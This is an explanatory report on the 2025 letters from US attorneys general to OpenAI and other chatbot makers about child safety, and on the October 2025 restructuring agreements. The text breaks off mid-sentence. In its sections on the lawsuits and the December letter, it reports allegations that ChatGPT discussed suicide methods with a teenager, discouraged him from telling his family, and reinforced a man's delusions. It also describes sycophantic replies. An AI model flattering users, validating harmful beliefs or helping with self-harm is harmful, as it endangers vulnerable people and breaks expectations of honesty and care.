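# The Delaware and California attorneys general's September 2025 letter to OpenAI on child safety

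## OpenAI's restructuring, the two states' powers and the reported deaths

On 5 September 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI's board that they had serious concerns about the safety of its chatbot, ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers. Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, and they told the board that the company's charitable mission required safe products.

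A US state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and enforces its consumer protection law, so any of the fifty could have written to OpenAI about a dangerous product or sued over one. Delaware and California had further authority because OpenAI began as a charity and a charity still controlled it. Its founders set up OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit) in 2015. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A charity's directors must serve the purpose in its founding documents, and attorneys general enforce that duty. The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so these two offices were responsible for overseeing any change in its structure, according to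 WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

### What the two offices could do

In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For most charities these are a large, changing group of people, and for OpenAI they are, on paper, everyone. Individual beneficiaries ordinarily cannot sue the directors, so the attorney general does so for them. Jennings could question OpenAI, object to a transaction she thought contrary to its mission, and sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery to block it.

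Bonta has authority over charitable assets. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act requires charities that operate or hold property in the state to register with the attorney general and report every year, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The attorney general can investigate them, compel documents and testimony, and ask a court to stop or remedy misuse of their assets. OpenAI was already subject to these requirements. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, notes that the company had reported an earlier change of structure to the California office in a November 2020 registration filing.

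Private critics have much less legal power than the attorneys general. Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, applied to Bonta's office for permission to sue in the attorney general's name (relator status), but the office refused.

Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that the restructuring needed the approval of both attorneys general. This was true in effect, but legally OpenAI needed only that neither office go to court. A California statute requires nonprofits that run health facilities to get the attorney general's consent before they sell or transfer their assets, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that it did not apply to OpenAI. Critics had also raised the scope of Bonta's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law. OpenAI declined to debate either issue while it was in "productive cooperation"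 with the two offices, which left it free to contest them later. How far California could reach into the governance of a Delaware corporation therefore remained untested, and both sides had some reason to negotiate.

### The restructuring up to September 2025

The structure under review dated from 2019. OpenAI's directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

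In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to take its core business out of the nonprofit's control. Jennings's review began on 9 October 2024. That December OpenAI published its own proposal to separate the for-profit arm from the nonprofit. By January 2025 Bonta's office was also making inquiries, and told The Markup (2025) that it was committed to protecting charitable assets "for their intended purpose".

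Two groups of critics then pressed the attorneys general to do more. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders sent Bonta the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025). They asked him to sue, to halt the restructuring in the meantime, and to move the charitable assets to one or more nonprofits with boards independent of OpenAI. They mainly wanted the charity to get a fair price if it gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Two weeks later more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees, wrote an open letter to both attorneys general. Goldman reported that this group cared less about the price than about control. They believed no payment could make up for the nonprofit losing its say over how OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence. They also said the plan would strip the two attorneys general of their existing oversight.

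OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The caps on returns would end, and the nonprofit would receive shares in exchange. OpenAI called this transaction the recapitalization. It credited the reversal partly to its talks with the two attorneys general, so they had already used their leverage to win one large concession four months before their child safety letter.

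On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a defense against the April petition, arguing that the petitioners were attacking a conversion that nobody now proposed. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The lawyers also rejected the charge that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. They said those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the for-profit arm, which it still held, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, according to an independent valuation. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit maker of the Firefox browser, as a precedent for a charity that pursues its mission through a business.

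In the same letter, the lawyers assured Bonta that OpenAI would pursue its mission "with safety as a top priority" and that the nonprofit's commitment to leading the industry in safety was key to that work. When Jennings and Bonta argued in September that the mission required safe products, they were holding OpenAI to its own lawyers' description of the mission.

OpenAI's need for investment made the two offices hard to ignore. In March 2025 OpenAI completed a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Goldman reported that it could secure the full sum only if it finished restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its existing structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". A lawsuit from either state might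 well have run past the deadline, even if OpenAI eventually won, which gave each attorney general influence even over matters on which a court might never have issued an order.

By early September 2025 the revised plan was pending before both offices. Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, that week and sent their letter on the Friday. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), a commentary by lawyers who follow attorneys general, noted that the two officials based the letter on this power, stating that the recapitalization was "subject to review" so that they could protect the nonprofit's beneficiaries and its mission. Jennings completed her review on 28 October 2025 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

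Some critics thought the revised plan was no better than the first. A week after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion. The next day Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, responded in a *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. He argued that the nonprofit had become a rubber stamp for the business it was supposed to control, and that making it the largest shareholder as well would leave the business answerable to almost nobody else. He also asked whether $100 billion was enough, since OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in under two years, apparently in large part because investors expected the caps to be removed. Weissman cited the recent deaths as well. Any AI company might fall short on safety, but OpenAI's charitable mission emphasized it, so he saw the failure as a sign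 that profit had displaced the mission.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, ten days before the attorneys general sent their letter. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Another family had brought a similar suit against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous fall, and the judge in that case had let most of the claims proceed.

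In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), which no court has yet tested, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. By March 2025, they say, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, and the messages eventually exceeded 650 a day. They also say that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs, and offered to draft a note.

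A large part of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's software detected. OpenAI runs automated moderation that scores messages for the probability that they involve self-harm. The Raines give these figures for their son's conversations:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
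- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16.

None of this, the parents allege, ever stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse outright to reproduce a copyrighted book.

The figures support two different complaints. The Raines argue that the system had every capability needed to identify a user in crisis and that OpenAI chose not to act on it. They also report that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of context. That looks more like a detector that failed than a warning that OpenAI ignored. Either could count as a design defect, but the remedy would be a duty to intervene if OpenAI ignored warnings and better detection if the detector failed. The flags also don't show that any employee saw them.

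The parents attribute Adam's death to OpenAI's choices about GPT-4o, the model he used. They point to a memory feature that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and replies that encouraged the user to keep talking. They allege that Altman moved the model's launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also say that OpenAI's written rules conflicted, requiring the model to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to assume good intentions and not ask users to clarify what they meant.

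GPT-4o had a perfect score on OpenAI's test for self-harm instructions. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI got that score by asking the model a single harmful question, recording the answer and moving on. OpenAI switched to multi-turn dialogues to test GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5. A single-question test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a conversation that goes on for months, which is the situation the Raines describe.

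The parents sued for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors. They later amended their complaint (*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*).

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he ever used it. The Raines concede that ChatGPT sometimes supplied crisis resources, which they call perfunctory, but argue that it continued the discussion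 afterwards. Much of the dispute is therefore about causation, and about whether a referral to help is an adequate safeguard when the same conversation then continues.

No court had decided those questions by December 2026. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT from around California and paused them all until a single judge could take charge (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported this step and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The pause barred motions over evidence and challenges to the complaints. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San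 Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, still treated whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

### The deaths in Connecticut

Jennings and Bonta also cited a murder-suicide involving only adults. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Judge Murphy coordinated that suit and others with the Raine case. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge there declined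 to pause the case for the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026).

Neither estate had sued when the attorneys general wrote, so they were relying on news reports about the Connecticut deaths. Including the case still widened what they were asking of OpenAI. Age limits and parental controls, the settings that let a parent supervise a teenager's account, might have helped someone like Adam Raine, but not a 56-year-old man whose delusions a chatbot was allegedly reinforcing, or his mother, whose estate does not base its claim on her using ChatGPT.

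## The attorneys general's letters of August, September and December 2025

Jennings and Bonta joined 42 other attorneys general in a child safety letter to the AI industry eleven days before sending their own letter to OpenAI. In December, a coalition that included Jennings but not Bonta sent the industry a second, much more detailed letter.

### August: a warning to the industry

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the first letter on 25 August on behalf of a bipartisan coalition. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee led the coalition with the attorneys general of Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina. Such a letter states a shared position but is not binding by itself.

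Meta was the letter's main example. Reuters had obtained Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. The attorneys general wrote that Meta had approved chatbots that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with users as young as eight. Meta said it had since removed the language, according to Awesome Capital's *States warn OpenAI of ‘serious concerns’ with chatbot* (2025), a repost of a report in The Hill. Many of the signatories had already written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. The letter also cited two lawsuits. One, against Google, alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. OpenAI received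 the letter, but none of the examples concerned it. The Raines filed their suit the day after the letter.

The attorneys general relied mainly on consumer protection. Because the companies benefit from children's use of their products, they wrote, "you have a legal obligation to them as consumers". Every signatory could use this theory against any company, however it was organized. They added that the companies had immediate access to data on how children used the chatbots, so they were best placed to prevent harm. They also raised criminal law, arguing that conduct that would be a crime if a person did it is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". But they named no statute and asked for no particular safeguard, only that companies always err on the side of child safety. The association acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions.

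The attorneys general ended the August letter with a warning: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They admitted that government had moved too slowly against social media companies and said they did not intend to repeat the mistake. The word "knowingly" limited the warning to harm a company knew about. Meta had approved its guidelines as written policy, so knowledge was easy to allege. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Skrmetti made a similar distinction, saying that people can fix an algorithm that goes astray but that Meta's leaders had adopted guidelines that authorized grooming. The Raines instead accuse OpenAI of a dangerous design and of failing to act on its own automated warnings, so a state that wanted to hold OpenAI to the August standard would have to show how much the company knew.

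This letter has 13 addressees: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity AI, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika. Luka makes Replika, so these amount to 12 companies. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* counted 11 recipients, and the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* listed 12, leaving out Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The 44 signatures come from 42 states and two territories, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Bonta and Jennings are among the 44, though some reports implied that they signed in addition to them.

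### September: Jennings and Bonta write to OpenAI's board

Jennings and Bonta addressed their own letter to OpenAI's board and its chair, Bret Taylor, whereas the August letter had gone to chief executives. The board was the right recipient for an argument about the mission because its directors must serve that mission. They seem to have also enclosed the August letter, judging by the title of the file posted with Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*.

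In their September letter, the Delaware and California attorneys general wrote that they had told OpenAI's lawyers at a meeting in Wilmington earlier that week that safety was "a non-negotiable priority, especially when it comes to children". They had spent months reviewing the restructuring, aiming for rigorous oversight of OpenAI's "safety mission". They had now read "deeply troubling reports" of dangerous interactions between chatbots and users, including reports of Adam Raine's suicide and the murder-suicide in Connecticut.

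The attorneys general concluded that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work," WHYY reported. If the news reports were right, that was a fair judgment about those two cases, but it does not show how often ChatGPT's safeguards worked for other people in distress. The two offices were still asking OpenAI for information about its precautions when they wrote the letter.

Jennings and Bonta then wrote that the deaths had brought into focus "the real-world challenges, and importance, of implementing OpenAI's mission", according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*. Cryptopolitan's *State AGs warn OpenAI over child safety concerns with ChatGPT* (2025) quoted them as saying that this mission was to benefit all humanity, "including children". Before OpenAI could benefit anyone, they wrote, it had to ensure that "adequate safety measures are in place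 to not harm". They therefore regarded the safe deployment of AI as "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and said their offices would require and enforce it.

Their requests were general. They wanted information about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance, and they expected immediate remedies, according to Particle.news' *California, Delaware AGs Warn OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety for Youth*. They also told the board that OpenAI and the industry were "not where they need to be in ensuring safety". The news reports that quote the letter at greatest length don't mention a deadline, a specific penalty, or a standard the two offices would use to judge whether ChatGPT was safe enough.

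The letter's wording on the recapitalization was also milder than the headlines. The two officials wrote that as their dialogue with OpenAI over the plan continued, "we must work to accelerate and amplify safety". The Financial Times reported this as a threat to block the restructuring, and *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn* (Miller, 2025) described the plan as being in jeopardy. The Financial Times quoted no explicit threat, but its reading was reasonable. The officials were deciding whether to oppose the transaction and had just told the company that they would enforce safety, so the connection would have been clear to OpenAI's lawyers.

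Bonta was blunter in a public statement: "OpenAI purports to build AI to benefit all of humanity. Humanity includes children." He had that week expressed "extreme dismay" at the company's approach to safety, and added that "one child harmed is one too many". He and Jennings particularly wanted the nonprofit's safety mission to remain "front and center" in the restructuring, according to Briefly's *OpenAI reorg at risk as Attorneys General push AI safety*.

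OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the letter. It had announced parental controls three days earlier, after the Raines sued. Later in September, Altman and other executives met Bonta. On 23 September Bonta told Bloomberg News that he was "encouraged" and had found Altman "authentically committed" to fixing the problems (republished in Insurance Journal, 2025). His tone was much softer than it had been less than three weeks earlier, although much of what he praised was still only planned. He still wanted OpenAI to work out what had gone wrong in the Raine case and to verify users' ages. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company prioritized user safety and agreed that teenagers should have different standards of privacy and freedom than adults.

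### From the charitable mission to child safety

Jennings and Bonta based their argument on OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to benefit all of humanity and not to advance anyone's private gain. Humanity includes children, and a product that injures them does not benefit them, so directors who must pursue that purpose must also try to prevent such injuries.

OpenAI's unusually broad mission makes this argument stronger than it would be at most charities. If a museum shop sells a faulty toaster, the buyer has an ordinary consumer complaint that has little to do with art. But OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit everyone, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from former employees and others, had stressed to the attorneys general in April. A teenager who uses ChatGPT is therefore both a customer and one of the people the charity exists to serve.

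When OpenAI's lawyers defended its charitable record to Bonta in May, they cited ChatGPT's reach, including among younger users. That left OpenAI badly placed to argue that the harm ChatGPT did was irrelevant to its mission. The argument would be that the mission concerns artificial general intelligence, which ChatGPT in 2025 was not by OpenAI's own definition, so the chatbot's safety was a matter for consumer law rather than the charity's purpose.

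The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is also ambiguous. It could mean that humanity as a whole should end up better off, even if some people are seriously harmed. Hospitals and vaccines benefit the public although a few patients die of complications, and nobody concludes from one such death that a hospital's directors have betrayed its charitable purpose. Or the phrase could mean that everyone should benefit, with no group left to bear the harms. Bonta's remark that one harmed child is too many fits the second reading, but a charity that had to guarantee that no child was ever harmed could hardly release any widely used product. The phrase does not mention safety, although OpenAI's certificate of incorporation also refers to distributing the technology safely and to research on safety policy. Jennings's office later said the nonprofit had a "public safety mission" in Delaware News (2025).

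The duty is therefore easier to defend if it concerns the directors' conduct. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, and mainly fault them for ignoring clear warnings. A board that learned of deaths and did nothing would be in a weak position, but one that investigated and changed the product would probably be safe even if the changes proved inadequate. The September letter put the warning in writing, so after 5 September no director could plausibly claim not to have known about the reports.

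An engineer can't tell from any of this what to build. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time. If it mishandled a conversation about suicide with one in a million of them each week, that would be about 700 people. The mission gives no basis for deciding whether such a product is safe. Bonta told Bloomberg that perfection was "impossible" but insisted that Adam Raine's death was avoidable. A product standard would have to specify what is required between those two positions.

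It would also have to settle conflicts between young users' interests. OpenAI could make ChatGPT end every conversation that mentions suicide, and a regulator could easily check that it did, but the rule might cut off a teenager who had told nobody else. Alerting parents could save one child and put another, whose parent is abusive, in more danger. Verifying ages means collecting personal information from adults as well. Reasonable directors could decide each of these questions differently and all claim to be serving humanity.

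A legislature can set much more specific requirements, as in the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, a California bill that Bonta endorsed soon afterwards. As Singer and colleagues describe it, the bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable of" conduct such as encouraging self-harm, offering therapy, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and validating a child at the expense of accuracy or safety. It defined a companion chatbot, said what a company had to know about a user's age, set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and let parents sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Courts would have had much to settle about the meaning of "foreseeably capable", but a company could apply that test to a product before release, which it cannot do with the charitable mission.

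The mission argument therefore supports a duty on the board to take known dangers seriously, but it is a poor basis for demanding any particular feature. That would have been a weakness in court, though it mattered less in September 2025 because OpenAI still needed both offices not to oppose the recapitalization. Bonta acknowledged in the Bloomberg interview that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to make changes. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the eventual deal as the result of months of "acrimonious negotiations" with parties who could block it, and cites the "scorching" September letter as an example of the pressure.

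The letter's vagueness may have helped the attorneys general. The letter set no threshold, so OpenAI could not know when it had done enough and had good reason to offer more than the minimum. But the two offices would lose this leverage when the review ended, unless they wrote their demands into its terms.

### December: detailed demands

The third letter, dated 9 December, went to the legal representatives of the same 13 addressees. The copy from the Iowa Attorney General (2025) carries 42 signatures, including Jennings's but not Bonta's. Both had reached agreements with OpenAI in October, so an agreement alone cannot explain why only one of them signed. Skrmetti, who had led the August coalition, did not sign either. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania was among the leaders of the December coalition (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

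The coalition wrote about children again, but also about adults, and described two kinds of chatbot reply. It called a reply sycophantic if the model single-mindedly pursued the user's approval, for example by flattering them, validating doubts or fueling anger. It called a reply delusional if it was false or likely to mislead, including when a chatbot presented itself as human. The second definition is broad enough to include ordinary factual mistakes, though the coalition was mainly worried about chatbots that assure delusional people that they are sane.

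Its list of harms included the Raine and Connecticut cases, the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 35-year-old in Florida and of a 76-year-old from New Jersey, and reports of poisoning, domestic violence and hospitalization for psychosis. Many of these come from press reports, which cannot by themselves establish that a chatbot caused the harm. The coalition also described conversations with accounts registered to children. In one, a bot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a bot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Most of these examples come from a single report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, so they are weak evidence about the other companies that received the letter.

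This was the only one of the three letters to propose a technical cause. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies shape what the model produces. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and the coalition argued that giving too much weight to ratings, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, makes a model more sycophantic than its developer intended. It cited OpenAI's May 2025 account of how this had happened to ChatGPT.

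The legal section was also fuller. The coalition said the companies might be violating laws on defective products, failure to warn, unfair or deceptive practices and children's online privacy. It also mentioned criminal laws against encouraging crimes or coercing someone into suicide, state rules against giving mental health advice without a license, and Maryland and Vermont statutes on online services for children. The coalition did not mention OpenAI's charitable mission, which could not have applied to Meta or Google, and most of the signatories had no particular authority over OpenAI's nonprofit.

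The coalition made 16 numbered demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Among other things, it wanted them to:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
- recall a product if they could not stop dangerous outputs
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and make named executives responsible for safety
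- submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish what they found
- log incidents publicly, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and notify users whom the outputs might have harmed
- publish a protocol for when they would report conversations about self-harm, violence or illegal drugs to parents, police or mental health professionals
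- adapt conversations to the user's age

A company could answer most of these with a yes or a no, which it could not do with the September letter. Some are still hard to apply. Because the definition of a delusional output is broad, the duty to notify users could produce so many notices about minor errors that users miss a serious warning. The coalition also did not say what test result would be good enough, so it did not specify how safe a chatbot has to be.

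No company needed approval from the 42 attorneys general in December, so if the companies ignored the deadline, each state would have to investigate or sue under its own laws. According to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*, the coalition wrote as President Donald Trump was moving to curb state regulation of AI by executive order. Most of the laws the coalition cited are general ones that predate chatbots, so an order aimed at AI-specific statutes would probably be less able to affect them.

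| | 25 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Chief executives at 13 addressees, including OpenAI | OpenAI's board | Legal representatives of the same 13 addressees |
| Harm | Sexualized chats with children; alleged encouragement of suicide and violence | A teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide | Sycophantic and delusional replies to adults and children; sexual and other dangerous chats with children |
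| Legal basis | Duties to children as consumers; criminal law | OpenAI's charitable mission | Consumer protection, product liability, privacy, criminal and child safety laws |
| Demands | Err on the side of child safety | Information on safety and governance; immediate remedies | 16 safeguards, with commitments due by 16 January 2026 |
| Leverage | Possible later enforcement by each state | The pending review of the recapitalization | Possible later enforcement by each state |

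## The October 2025 restructuring agreements and how the two states have supervised them

Jennings and Bonta wrote part of their September demand into the terms on which they allowed the recapitalization. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day (the Delaware statement), and the transaction closed. The OpenAI nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new PBC and received a stake worth about $130 billion. Most of the safety terms concern who makes decisions and on what grounds, and only one sentence of the California memorandum mentions teenagers.

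### The safety terms in California

The California Attorney General (2025) published the 28-paragraph memorandum in full. Paragraph 8 comes closest to the September letter's argument that the charitable mission requires safe products. It requires the PBC's charter to say that directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when they decide safety and security issues. This puts them in nearly the same position on safety as the directors of a charity.

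This controls the directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director could consider only the mission and still sincerely conclude that humanity gains more from a useful model now than from three more months of testing how it talks to teenagers. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September. A model that helps someone build a weapon obviously qualifies. Whether ChatGPT should alert a parent might qualify too, or the company might call it a product decision and take commercial considerations into account.

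Paragraphs 9 to 11 let the nonprofit enforce safety decisions. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety in developing and deploying models. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety actions, and Bonta's office must receive a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He may attend every PBC board meeting and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

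That last power matters for teenagers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for halting further development when a model reaches critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. A model could stay well below those levels and still discourage a suicidal 15-year-old from telling his parents, and under paragraph 11 the committee could stop that model.

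The exact scope of the approval right is less clear. Paragraph 9 refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and to "current practice" before the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution, and OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract.

Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff to do so every quarter or more often as needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda and supply "timely information" about its operations and its progress toward the mission. The agenda does not have to include child safety, though Bonta's staff could add it.

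Bonta gave up little in return. He promised not to object to the recapitalization, provided OpenAI had left out no material facts. Paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, and in paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he could still sue OpenAI over ChatGPT under consumer law. In paragraph 24 OpenAI accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over disputes about the memorandum, which was useful to California given the doubts about its authority over a Delaware corporation.

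### Paragraph 12 and the promise on teenagers

In paragraph 12, OpenAI agreed that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The paragraph does not list the measures, set a standard for judging them or give a date. The agreement is more exact about notices. Under paragraph 20, a notice that reaches Bonta's office after 5:00 p.m. counts as arriving on the next business day.

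OpenAI would breach the promise if it scrapped its protections for teenagers without replacing them. The promise binds both the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, because the memorandum defines OpenAI to include them all. The words "and others" extend it to adults, including people in the position of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. It has no expiry date, since the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

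Anything less drastic would be hard to challenge. California could argue that "continue" requires OpenAI to maintain at least the level of protection it had in October 2025, when its parental controls were a month old. OpenAI could reply that its promise to keep taking measures doesn't require it to keep any particular one. The wording favors OpenAI because it promised to "mitigate" risks, which means reducing them by some amount, and even a weak measure does that.

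Bonta could not easily fill the gap by relying on whatever Altman and other executives had told him in September. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms, and no other understanding on the same subject, "oral or otherwise", binds the parties.

The loosely worded promise in paragraph 12 needs some way of testing whether OpenAI is keeping it, such as a report on teenage users or a set of agreed measurements, but the paragraph includes neither. The loose wording itself is reasonable, because OpenAI was still changing its protections that autumn and a fixed list of features might have been obsolete within a year. Bonta had also kept his consumer protection powers.

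### The Delaware statement

None of the eight commitments in Jennings's press release mentions teenagers. Paragraph 10 of the full Delaware statement does, according to Not For Private Gain, which matched the two states' agreements paragraph by paragraph. It summarizes both states' terms on teenagers in the same words: OpenAI continues to mitigate risks to teens and others.

| Commitment | California memorandum | Delaware statement | In Jennings's press release? |
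|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Paragraph 8 | Paragraph 6 | Yes |
| Committee oversees safety and has a contractual approval right | Paragraph 9 | Paragraph 7 | Oversight only |
| Committee chair stays off the PBC's board | Paragraph 10 | Paragraph 8 | Yes |
| Committee can halt a release | Paragraph 11 | Paragraph 9 | Yes |
| OpenAI continues to mitigate risks to teens and others | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 10 | No |
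| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Paragraph 18 | Paragraph 16 | No |
| Advance notice of major changes in control or mission | Paragraph 19 | Paragraph 17 | Yes |
| Headquarters stay in California | Paragraph 1 | None | No |

Seven weeks after writing to OpenAI about a teenager's death, Jennings presented the outcome mainly as a governance reform. Her office had hired independent counsel and a financial adviser to examine the transaction, and the Delaware Department of Justice said her priorities were that the safety mission come first, that the nonprofit have control and that it be treated fairly. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured ensured that "safety will be prioritized", that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI would stay in California.

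### An illustration: a model unsafe for teenagers

Suppose the committee reviews a new model in 2027, and testers have found that over several weeks of conversation it encourages teenagers to hide self-harm from their families. The model is below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the PBC's managers want to release it on schedule.

The committee can halt the release under paragraph 11, or allow it on condition that OpenAI keeps the model away from minors. The PBC's own board could also stop it, and would have to base that decision only on the mission. If the PBC went ahead against the committee's order, the nonprofit could enforce its contract or remove the PBC's directors. Neither attorney general can halt a release directly, so they would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

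The two attorneys general might not learn in time that the safety committee had found a model unsafe or that managers were resisting its advice. OpenAI must give California notice before it materially changes the committee's authority or before the nonprofit consents to changes such as a sale of control, but it does not have to give notice of either of those problems. The subject could come up at a quarterly meeting, possibly after the model's release. The annual report that OpenAI must publish on its progress toward the mission would probably come later still. Otherwise, the two offices would depend on their own questions, a subpoena, an employee who came forward or the press.

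What California would have to prove depends on what went wrong:

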